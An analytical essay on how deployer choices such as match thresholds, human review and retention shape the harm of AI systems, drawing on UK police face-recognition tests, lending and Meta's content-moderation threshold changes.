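# How deployment choices, rather than the model, can decide the harm an AI system does

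## What the deployer decides and what the model fixes

An organisation that uses an AI model must decide things the model leaves open, such as whom to examine, how strong a result must be before anyone acts on it, who checks the result first, and how long to keep it. These choices affect how much harm the model does and who suffers it. For example, the journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face-search software for custody photographs was biased. The chiefs raised the similarity score at which two faces count as a possible match, then restored the old score the next month. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the same software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The software made no wrong matches when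 the required score was 0.9. At 0.8, it wrongly returned someone in 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database, and in 0.04% of such searches for White people.

The *model* is the trained component that turns an input into a score, a label, a text or an action. Here it is the algorithm that scores how similar the faces in two photographs are. The *system* is the model together with the data, rules, software and people through which its output has effects, including the custody photographs, the officers who look at the results and the instructions they work under. The *developer* builds the model (EU law uses the word "provider"). The *deployer* puts the system to use and chooses its settings. The deployer may also be the developer, as when a social media company trains its own filter for hateful posts. A *setting* is any operational choice that the deployer can change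 without changing the model, such as a number typed into a box or a rule that two officers must agree before anybody knocks on a door. A company's standing instructions for a chatbot are also a setting, whereas retraining the chatbot produces a different model.

"The deployer" can be several bodies. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the custody-photo algorithm from Cognitec. The ministry provides the database jointly with the National Police Chiefs' Council, and police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches on it a month. An outsider could not easily tell which of them controls a particular setting.

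### From the camera to the complaint

When the railway police use live face recognition at a London station, the system compares passing faces with a list of wanted people. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets out what happens to an innocent man who walks through and, for most steps, who decides it.

The camera scans the man's face because he walked through the part of the station it covers. An authorising officer, normally a superintendent or above, approved the place and the hours. That officer first had to consider whether ordinary police work, a shorter operation or fewer cameras would be enough. The man could have walked around the area, because officers have no power to make anyone show their face to the camera.

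The software compares him with a *watchlist*, the set of people the police are looking for. Under national guidance, the College of Policing's *Watchlist*, the authorising officer approves the criteria for the list. At British Transport Police, staff compile the list no more than 24 hours before the operation, and the head of intelligence or a deputy then approves it. It consists almost entirely of custody photographs.

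The software then produces a *score*. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, it finds the face in the picture, turns its features into a numerical template and calculates how similar that template is to others in the database. The developer, in this case the Japanese firm NEC, set this method when it built the model. The police cannot change it, but they do affect the images it uses. Bad lighting, a poor custody photograph or a dense crowd can all make the scores less reliable.

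Suppose the man scores 0.62 against the photograph of a wanted burglar. What happens next depends on the *threshold*, the score at which the system acts. If the threshold is 0.6, which POST gives as the figure in some live police systems, the system sends an alert. If it is 0.64, the system sends no alert and deletes his facial data at once. The Home Office states in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that the police, as users of the system, choose the threshold. They can't copy it from a force with different software, because each algorithm has its own scale. The Cognitec figures above run between 0 and 1, but in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test of a newer product, a sensible threshold was 3,500.

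*Human review* follows the alert. An operator and an officer on the ground compare the two pictures and consider whether the light, the camera or the man's appearance could have caused a false match. The officer makes the final decision on whether to approach him. The alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention, but a stop can still be unpleasant. Wilding and Boffey describe the case of Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, and he has taken the force to court.

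The force's own policy sets how long it keeps the record, within data protection law. The force must delete facial data from an alert within 24 hours of the operation and camera footage within 31 days, unless an investigation or a complaint requires it to keep either for longer. Finally, the man can appeal by complaining to the force, and outside bodies may also get involved, including the Information Commissioner, the Independent Office for Police Conduct and the courts. People other than the deployer may make the decision at this last stage, but only after the stop has happened.

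The developer mainly supplied the score, and nearly everything else was up to the police. They currently have fairly wide discretion because Parliament has passed no law specifically on police face recognition. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers proposed a statute with specific powers and duties and an independent body to enforce standards.

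Other systems work in much the same way. A bank decides which applicants to score and which records to consult, a model estimates the probability that each applicant will default, and the bank sets the probability at which it refuses a loan. The bank also decides whether staff review refusals and what applicants can do about them. A social media platform might use a model to estimate the probability that a post breaks the rules, and remove the post if that probability is high enough.

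### Wrong alerts, missed people and base rates

The man in the station is a *false positive* because the system flagged him when it should not have. A wanted person who walks past without an alert is a *false negative*. The model and the threshold affect how often each occurs, but the value of an alert also depends on the *base rate*, which here is the share of people scanned who are actually wanted. In a station crowd, that share is tiny.

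Suppose 100,000 people pass the camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system finds 9 of the 10. Its false positive identification rate is 0.1%, so one in every 1,000 people who are not on the list sets off an alert. With 99,990 people not on the list, that makes about 100 wrong alerts. Of the 109 alerts in total, 9 are right, or 8%. If the rate falls to 0.01%, there are about 10 wrong alerts and 47% of alerts are right.

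The starting figures are ordinary. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) uses nine in ten and 0.1% to illustrate its definitions, and British Transport Police tell their staff that the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. A force could meet that standard even if eleven of every twelve alerts were wrong.

For a base rate *b*, a share *h* of wanted people found and a false positive rate *f*, the share of alerts that are right is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The formula makes it easy to try other cases:

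| Wanted people among 100,000 | False positive rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

In the bottom row, the police use the system in a place where wanted people are ten times as common. The model and the threshold are unchanged, but the share of alerts that are correct rises as much as it did when the false positive rate fell. The number of innocent people flagged hardly changes, at about a hundred. A force that reports only the share of correct alerts would show the same improvement in both cases.

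The middle row makes raising the threshold look slightly better than it is. If the police get the lower rate by requiring a higher score, they will usually miss some of the 9 people they were finding before. A better model could lower the rate without missing those people.

Real deployments can do far better than any row of the table. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%, about 300 times lower than the 0.1% in the example. The laboratory's worst case for that force's algorithm, at the settings the force uses, was one false positive in 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 images. At that rate, the example would produce about 17 wrong alerts, and roughly a third of all alerts would be correct.

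The number of alerts does not show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because a false negative produces no alert. To measure this, police put volunteers on a special watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how many the software picks up. In the laboratory's tests, the Metropolitan Police's algorithm picked up 89% of them.

The false alert rate also depends on the stage at which it is measured. British Transport Police calculate it twice, first from the software's raw alerts and again after the operator has dismissed those that look wrong. The first figure describes the model at a given threshold in a given place. The second also reflects the operator's judgment, so a force could improve it by training its operators better.

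### The claim under examination

Keeping the same model but changing the deployment settings, within the range deployers really use, can change the harm more than a realistic change of model would.

The comparison has to stay within settings that somebody would actually choose, because any model performs terribly with its threshold at zero. The alternative model has to be one the deployer could have had, such as a rival product or the supplier's next version, not a coin toss or a machine that never errs. The word "can" limits the claim to some deployments, so a few solid cases would establish it, but they wouldn't show that it holds in most places.

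Let H(*m*, *s*) be the harm from running model *m* under settings *s*. Let *m*′ be another model and *s*₁′ its nearest equivalent of settings *s*₁. The claim is that for some real deployments, the gap between H(*m*, *s*₁) and H(*m*, *s*₂) is larger than the gap between H(*m*, *s*₁) and H(*m*′, *s*₁′). Thresholds do not carry over from one algorithm to another, so the new model needs its own. One reasonable choice is the threshold at which it finds the same share of wanted people as the old model did.

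The difficulty with H is that there is more than one kind of harm. With a higher threshold, the system flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted ones, and the remaining errors may fall on different groups. Anyone who tests the claim has to specify which harm they are counting, and may get a different answer if they count another kind.

A similar-sounding but trivial claim is that deploying a system at all is a choice. A police force that never uses its camera van will not stop anyone by mistake because of it. The same is true of any tool, and it doesn't help a force that has decided to use the van and wants to know how to run it.

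The model also matters. In *Police use of facial recognition*, the Home Office ranks the quality of the technology first for accuracy and mentions the threshold second. The National Physical Laboratory's two tests support this. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the newer Idemia algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and made no wrong matches for people who were not. The older Cognitec algorithm did not achieve both at any of the five thresholds for which the laboratory published results on the same images, and it appears that no other threshold would have let it do so. The photographs were generally good, though, and the laboratory notes that images of different quality may need a different threshold. With the threshold set at 2,010, the Idemia algorithm returned wrong matches in 5% of searches for people who were not in the database.

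Many people who work on AI safety make the broader claim that safety depends on context. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the operator needs to limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The example is convincing, but deployers control only the settings, and context includes much else, such as how frail the residents are.

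Incident records also support the broader claim. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, traces the dominant patterns of harm to deployment, institutional practice, interaction design and misuse. This is good evidence that much goes wrong outside the model. It is weaker evidence about settings, because incident records can't show what would have happened with the same model and a different threshold, or with the same threshold and a different model. Showing that requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Evaluators don't usually make such comparisons. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations test the model without its deployment context. Police face recognition is unusual in having published tests of the same algorithm at several thresholds.

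## Setting the match threshold in police face searches

The fullest of these tests concerns the Police National Database, which UK forces search when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. The picture may come from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a witness's phone. The software scores the face against about 19 million custody photographs and returns the highest-scoring ones in order. An operator then looks through these candidates for the suspect.

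The police can adjust the maximum number of candidates a search returns and the threshold score a candidate must reach. The software drops every candidate that scores below the threshold, so the list may be empty. Without a threshold, the list is always full, so a search for someone who has never been in custody returns only other people.

A face search needs a threshold even when the algorithm ranks candidates well. When the National Physical Laboratory ran the Cognitec algorithm without one, the algorithm ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. It still ranked somebody first when the person was not in the database. The score is the operator's only hint that the top candidate may be a stranger.

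Raising the threshold can only remove candidates from a list, and it can remove right ones as well as wrong ones. For any picture, let *g* be the score of the suspect's own custody photograph, if there is one, and let *x* be the highest score of any stranger in the database. At a threshold *T*, the search finds the suspect if *g* is at least *T*, and it returns a wrong candidate if *x* is at least *T*. An ideal threshold would lie above every *x* and below every *g*. Whether one exists depends on the model, the pictures and the size of the database.

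### The test of the Police National Database

The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. They were aged 12 to 76, and 168 were White, 111 Black and 98 Asian. Staff photographed them against a plain background, as a custody officer would, and again indoors and outdoors with a phone and an ordinary camera. The volunteers also took selfies. For the database, the laboratory used about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

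It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style photograph in the database and 3,914 without it. The table gives the results per 1,000 searches. The "missed" column covers searches for people who were in the database, and the other columns cover searches for people who were not.

| Threshold | Missed | Wrong candidate returned, all groups | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
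| 0.70 | 2 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, nearly all of the wrong returns for Black people came from searches for women. The rate for Black men was 4 per 1,000 searches. By age, the rate was 52 per 1,000 for people in their twenties and 1 per 1,000 for those over 41. All these figures count searches that returned at least one wrong candidate. One search can return several, so the number of wrong faces shown to operators could be higher.

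These errors put people with a custody photograph at risk, rather than the people in the CCTV pictures. Someone who happens to look like a suspect may be investigated as a result. Most wrong candidates come from the same group as the person in the picture, so a high error rate in searches for Black women mainly puts other Black women at risk.

The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the laboratory's standard error implies a true rate for them of about 5% to 15%. The White rate of 0.04% amounts to roughly one search. The ratio between the two rates is therefore unreliable, but the gap between White volunteers and the others is far too large to be chance.

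The test was also evenly balanced between groups, unlike police searches, so the laboratory reweighted its results at a threshold of 0.7 to match the people police arrest. The chance that a search for someone outside the database would return a wrong candidate fell from 34% to 13%, because White men, for whom the algorithm makes the fewest such errors, account for 69% of those arrests. They would be only 29% of the wrong top candidates, while Asian men, who account for 7% of the arrests, would be 27%.

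The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness between groups more than bias in the algorithm does. The same reweighting at a threshold of 0.8 gives about six wrong returns per 1,000 searches, nearly all of them in searches for Asian or Black people.

### Why a gap between groups can vanish

The gap in wrong matches between groups arises because the best-scoring stranger tends to score higher in searches for some groups than for others. If the threshold is above all of these scores, no search returns a stranger, and if it is below all of them, every search does, so in both cases there is no gap. In between, more of these scores exceed the threshold in some groups than in others, so those groups get more wrong matches.

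The threshold at which the algorithm looks most biased depends on whether bias is measured as a ratio or a difference. At 0.7, searches for Black women returned a wrong candidate about five times as often as searches for White women. At 0.8, they did so about a hundred times as often, but the difference fell from 567 per 1,000 searches to 98. The difference is the better guide to harm because it counts the additional wrong matches that one group bears.

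Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the gap in wrong matches but creates one in missed matches. At that setting, the algorithm missed 131 of every 1,000 Black people who were in the database, 87 of every 1,000 White people and 21 of every 1,000 Asian people. For Black men, it missed 170 of every 1,000. A missed match doesn't directly harm a suspect, who stays unidentified, but it may harm the victim of the crime. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, whose families would want the match.

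At a threshold of 0.85, both error rates were fairly low. The algorithm missed 26 people per 1,000 and returned a wrong candidate in 2 searches per 1,000. The laboratory judged the remaining differences in wrong matches between groups too small to test for significance, though Black women still had the highest rate, at 12 per 1,000. If police pictures were as good as the test pictures, 0.85 would be an attractive choice.

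### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office had some warning before the laboratory began its test. Wilding and Boffey report that the police database received a new search algorithm in 2021. In Home Office tests the next year, they write, it found seven times as many correct matches as before, but it also produced more false positives for women and performed unevenly across racial groups. The ministry commissioned the laboratory's test in the winter of 2023. In March 2024 it received draft results showing possible bias, according to a written answer by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*.

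Police chiefs raised the threshold after the warning of September 2024, but forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the National Police Chiefs' Council restored the old threshold the next month. According to the council's own documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold had greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex but had also significantly reduced operational effectiveness.

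The council made this decision for the whole country. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, and the Home Office issues no guidance on what it should be. The Home Office buys the algorithm and pays for the test, but the police choose the threshold, which determines how much of the measured bias reaches real searches.

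The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the reversal and about a week before the results came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

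The forces based their complaint on a fall in the share of searches returning a possible match, from 56% to 14% under the higher threshold. POST counts 252,798 searches of this kind in England and Wales in 2024, or about 21,000 a month. At that rate, nearly 9,000 more searches a month would have returned no possible match.

The share of searches that returned any candidates fell from 56% to 14% at the higher threshold, but this doesn't show how many true matches the police lost. Of every 100 searches, 42 stopped returning anyone. If the suspect in one of those searches had no custody photograph, every candidate had been a stranger, and the higher threshold only saved the police the work of ruling them out. The police lost a true match if the suspect's photograph had been on the list. That could have happened in anywhere from none of the 42 searches to all of them.

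The laboratory's results suggest that few of the 42 were real losses. On its pictures, a threshold of 0.9 still finds 92% of the people who are in the database, against nearly 100% at 0.7. If police pictures gave similar results, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would lose the right person in at most 8 of every 100 searches, so most of the searches that stopped returning matches would have been returning the wrong people. But a suspect's photograph can score much lower against a blurred CCTV still than against a good selfie, and a strict threshold would then discard many more true matches. The forces' complaint that a once effective tactic had become much less useful is some evidence that this happened.

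Police could settle the question by searching pictures from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the right person stayed on the list. Wilding and Boffey report no such count. Without one, the chiefs knew that they had reduced the bias and the number of leads, but not how many of the lost leads were useful.

### The defence, and what police use now

The Home Office and the police mainly argue that a search result is only a lead. A trained operator and then an investigating officer look at each candidate, and they must find other evidence before acting. Ministers also say that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups only in limited circumstances. At the settings police use, they say, it finds the right person in 99% of searches where that person is in the database, a figure Lord Hanson (2026), in *Biometrics*, gave the House of Lords in February. According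 to the chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database by November 2025.

The argument for a lower threshold has some merit. If checking a wrong candidate takes an operator ten minutes and a right one solves a rape, the police should accept a good many wrong candidates. The number should depend on the harm wrong candidates do and the benefit of right ones. But Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also waste police time.

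The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak reassurance because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. The human check is not fully dependable either. The police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a result was only a lead, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage. After a minister stressed that algorithms do not make the decisions, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary with further questions about race discrimination.

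The 99% figure covers only people who are in the database, so it doesn't address the complaint about bias, which concerns wrong matches for people who are not. It does help identify the threshold, which the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to disclose in December 2025. In its *Summary* of the test, the ministry reported a success rate of over 99% at the police's operational setting. On the test pictures, Cognitec's success rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the operational threshold was probably 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

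More recent figures support the same conclusion. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate for 291,341 police searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. This total may include searches of forces' own databases, so the 74% is not strictly comparable with the earlier percentages. Still, it is much closer to the 56% under the old threshold than to the 14% under the stricter one, so the stricter threshold was probably not in force.

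The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and expected it to enter service in 2026. But the inspectors reported in November that the algorithm in use was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. The most likely explanation is that police were still using Cognitec during the inspection, with a threshold of 0.8 or below. It is unclear whether they have since switched to Idemia's algorithm.

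### Live cameras and default settings

The laboratory had already found a similar pattern in a different algorithm. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use with live cameras. Volunteers walked past the cameras among the crowd during five police operations in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The laboratory later compared the recorded video with a list of 178,000 faces at several thresholds.

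| Threshold | Listed volunteers found | False positive identification rate | White people wrongly matched | Asian people wrongly matched | Black people wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 3 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

White volunteers made 45% of the walks and Black volunteers 29%, so the imbalance at 0.58 and 0.56 is even larger per walk than in the raw counts. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at 0.6 or above and recommended that police use a threshold in that range where they can. But only six people had a wrong match at 0.6, none of them White, and with so few cases a significance test could easily miss a real gap. It is safer to conclude that wrong matches at 0.6 are rare for everyone than that they are equally common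 across groups.

Police lists are much shorter than the one in the test, which lowers the rates. For a list of 10,000 with the same mix of people as the force's arrests, Mansfield estimated that a threshold of 0.56 would produce one wrong alert for every 920 Black women who pass the camera, and a threshold of 0.6 one for every 4,700. For White women, the estimate was fewer than one in 10,000 at either setting. At a busy London site, Black women could be stopped by mistake on most days at 0.56 but only now and then at 0.6.

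NeoFace also has settings for how clear and how frontal a face must be before the software tries to match it. An operator who wanted to find more people would have done better to relax these settings than to lower the threshold. When the laboratory relaxed them at a threshold of 0.6, the share of listed volunteers found rose from 85% to 89% and the false positive identification rate from 0.25% to 0.30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.58 instead would have raised the share found only to 88%, and the false positive identification rate to 0.48%.

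Mansfield also tested photographs of the kind an officer takes with a phone. With a threshold of 0.66, the only wrong person in the results would have been a volunteer's identical twin, and the software would have missed the right person in only five searches. Reflections in the person's glasses caused four of these misses, and deep shadows over the eyes caused the fifth. On live video, the software missed 21% of the people on the list at a slightly lower threshold of 0.64. The number of true matches lost to a strict threshold therefore depends heavily on the pictures, so the laboratory's Cognitec results can't show how many police lost in 2024.

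For ordinary searches of still images, both forces ran NeoFace with no threshold. Every search returned a full list of candidates, and the operator had to decide whether any of them was the suspect. In the test, the right person always came first if they were in the database, but the forces had no numerical cut-off to indicate when a suspect was not in it.

Essex and Suffolk police have chosen differently, according to the political news site PoliticsHome. They use another algorithm for live cameras, with a threshold of 0.55, which they say they set after testing by the University of Cambridge. At the time of the report, Essex had recorded one false match, which it blamed on a poor watchlist image. Suffolk had recorded none, but it had used the system only twice. Suffolk's policy allows an officer to go below 0.55 for a good enough reason, such as searching for suspects just after a terrorist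 attack.

NeoFace's supplier sets the default match threshold at 0.6, and the police have largely kept it. This worked reasonably well because the threshold suited the job. In 2018 there was a dispute over Rekognition, a general-purpose image recognition service that Amazon also sold to police, whose default threshold was unsuitable for police searches. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, used that default of 80% to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

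Amazon objected that the 80% threshold was meant for recognising things like furniture, and that it recommended 99% for police work. The technical point was reasonable, and the Cognitec results show how quickly wrong matches can disappear as a threshold rises. But Amazon was also admitting that it had supplied police with a product whose default setting it considered unsuitable for them, and a small department might well never change that setting. The test counted only wrong matches, so it could not show how many suspects a 99% threshold would miss.

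### Whether a better model removes the trade-off

A natural objection is that the police should buy a better algorithm instead of worrying about the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's results for Idemia strongly support this objection. On the same test pictures, the highest-scoring strangers scored between 1,077 and 3,051, while people's own photographs scored between 3,981 and 18,922. The algorithm therefore made no errors at thresholds between 3,051 and 3,981, so error rates could not differ between groups.

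The new algorithm, from Idemia, also spreads its mistakes more fairly across groups. At a threshold of 2,212 it returned a wrong candidate in 20 of every 1,000 searches for people outside the database, close to the 27 for the old Cognitec algorithm at 0.8. Idemia's rate was 15 per 1,000 for White people, 24 for Black people and 38 for Black women, while Cognitec's rates were 0.4, 55 and 99. Raising the threshold on the old algorithm can make errors rarer for all these groups, but it can't spread them this evenly.

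Police searches will be harder than the test. The real database holds about a hundred times as many photographs, which gives every suspect more chances to resemble a stranger. Bot Mutiny reports that auditors working on the inspection also found that police had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces in them. As a result, the lowest *g* will probably fall and the highest *x* will rise. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may then close, which would give the police a trade-off again, though probably a milder one than with Cognitec.

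On the test pictures, Cognitec at a threshold of 0.8 misses 1% of the people in the database and produces 27 wrong returns per 1,000 searches. The new algorithm, Idemia, misses the same share at a threshold of 6,040 and produces no wrong returns. If the police run Cognitec at 0.8, switching to Idemia would prevent 27 wrong returns per 1,000 searches, while lowering the Cognitec threshold to 0.75 would add 104. If they already run Cognitec at 0.75, switching would prevent 131 and going back to 0.8 would prevent 104. On this evidence, whether the model or the setting matters more depends on the threshold the police use now. They have not disclosed it, so outsiders cannot tell which matters more in the real system.

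The police could also choose a bad threshold with the new algorithm. If true matches in CCTV pictures often score below 3,000, forces will get fewer leads than they are used to and may ask for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024. At a threshold of 2,010, Idemia's false positive identification rate was 5%, nearly twice Cognitec's rate at a threshold of 0.8. For Black women, Idemia's rate was 91 per 1,000 searches, close to the 99 per 1,000 that caused the original problem.

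## Setting thresholds for removing posts and granting loans

Police chiefs switched between two face-search thresholds without an estimate of how much harm a wrong candidate does or how much good a right one does. The similarity scores were little help, because a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two faces match. Social media platforms and lenders often use models that do estimate probabilities, so they can set a threshold with a short calculation based on how much harm each of the two kinds of error does.

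### From the costs of error to a threshold

Suppose a model estimates that a post has a probability *p* of breaking a platform's rules. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly removing a harmless post and *M* the cost of leaving a harmful one up. Removal is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *pM*. Removal is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

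*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The platform should act when the probability that a post is harmful exceeds the damage from wrongly acting divided by the sum of that damage and the damage from wrongly leaving a post alone. If it considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed harmful post, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If it considers the missed post three times as bad, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%. A milder action can have a lower threshold because mistakes do less damage. Wrongly covering a post with a warning screen is less damaging than wrongly deleting it, so a platform can put screens on posts it is too unsure about to remove.

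A lender that earns 5 on a repaid loan and loses 45 on a default should lend only when the chance of default is below 5/(5 + 45), or 10%, which is its threshold for refusing a loan. At exactly 10% it breaks even, because on average nine out of ten loans are repaid, earning 45 in total, and the tenth loses 45.

This works only if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that about 80% of the posts the model scores at 80% break the rules. The formula then doesn't need a separate term for the base rate, because each probability already reflects it. In a country with twice as many harmful posts, more posts will score above 80%, but 80% is still the right threshold if each kind of mistake is as harmful there as elsewhere.

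The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. The lender's figure of 5 for *W* leaves out the loss to an applicant who is refused but would have repaid. If that loss is 10, *W* rises to 15 and the threshold to 25%. A default also hurts the borrower, and counting that harm raises *M* and lowers the threshold. A lender that counts only its own money has no reason to make either adjustment.

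### Meta's lower thresholds during the Israel-Hamas war

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has both raised and lowered its thresholds by large amounts. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, users posted an exceptional amount of violent and graphic material. Meta responded by lowering the confidence that its classifier, the model that scores posts, needed before removing such material, according to the *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation. In a companion case about a hostage video, the Board said Meta had done the same for hate speech, incitement and bullying. The lower thresholds applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages.

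Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta cut the threshold for what seems to be the filtering of hateful comments from 80% to 40% in several countries in the region, including Israel. Harmful comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta cut the threshold there to 25%. The Wall Street Journal's story on the episode, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), describes objections in an internal forum for Muslim employees. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world.

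If the scores were reliable probabilities, the employees had a point. A 40% threshold makes sense if missing a harmful comment is 1.5 times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, and a 25% threshold makes sense if it is three times as bad. Meta would have been treating the wrongful removal of a Palestinian's comment as half as bad as that of an Israeli's.

Meta's explanation was that more of the comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules. That is no reason to lower a threshold if the classifier's probabilities are reliable, but it can be a good reason if the classifier was trained on data from calmer times and its scores have become too low. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment breaks the rules, and a score of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, a sixth as high. If harmful comments became six times as common relative to harmless ones and the classifier kept scoring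 as before, a comment with a score of 40% would have an 80% chance of breaking the rules. A twelvefold rise would justify a threshold of 25% in the same way.

Meta could have tested this by asking people to label a sample of the comments that scored between 25% and 80%. The argument also depends on harmless comments looking the same as they did before the war. People who mourn or report deaths use some of the same words as people who celebrate them, so the classifier may have given higher scores to many harmless comments too.

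The Al-Shifa case was a wrongful removal from this period. In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City, with a caption condemning the attack. Meta's software removed the video as too graphic and then automatically rejected the user's appeal. After the Board took up the case, Meta said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited. It added that even if the video did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

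The lower threshold may not have caused this mistake. Meta's software rejected the appeal because the classifiers had high confidence that the video broke the rules, so Meta might have removed it under the old threshold too. Other settings clearly contributed. No human had to review the appeal, and the Oversight Board found that the software did not appear to be set up to use a warning screen when a caption condemned the violence.

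When Meta's software removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules, Meta withheld the "strikes" that can lead to a suspended account. This softened the effect of some errors, which reduces *W* and supports a somewhat lower threshold. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not a policy of erring towards removal when people are documenting possible war crimes. Meta had still not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, two months after the attack.

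### Higher thresholds from January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the opposite policy. Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content. It would focus the filters on illegal material and serious violations, and act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff."

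Meta had reason to think it removed too much. In December 2024 it was taking down millions of items a day, and one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting actions against large spam attacks, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). One might expect an error rate of this size from a threshold of around 80%, which allows up to a fifth of removals to be wrong even when the probabilities are reliable.

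By the end of March 2025, Meta had raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some off and, in some cases, added layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%, on a weekly basis. Meta then began to publish a worldwide figure for precision, the share of removals that are correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

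A platform can wrongly remove fewer posts by judging them better or by removing fewer overall, and Meta certainly removed fewer. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If removals halve and the same share of them are wrong, mistakes halve too. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items users produced, which could still be more than 100 million mistakes.

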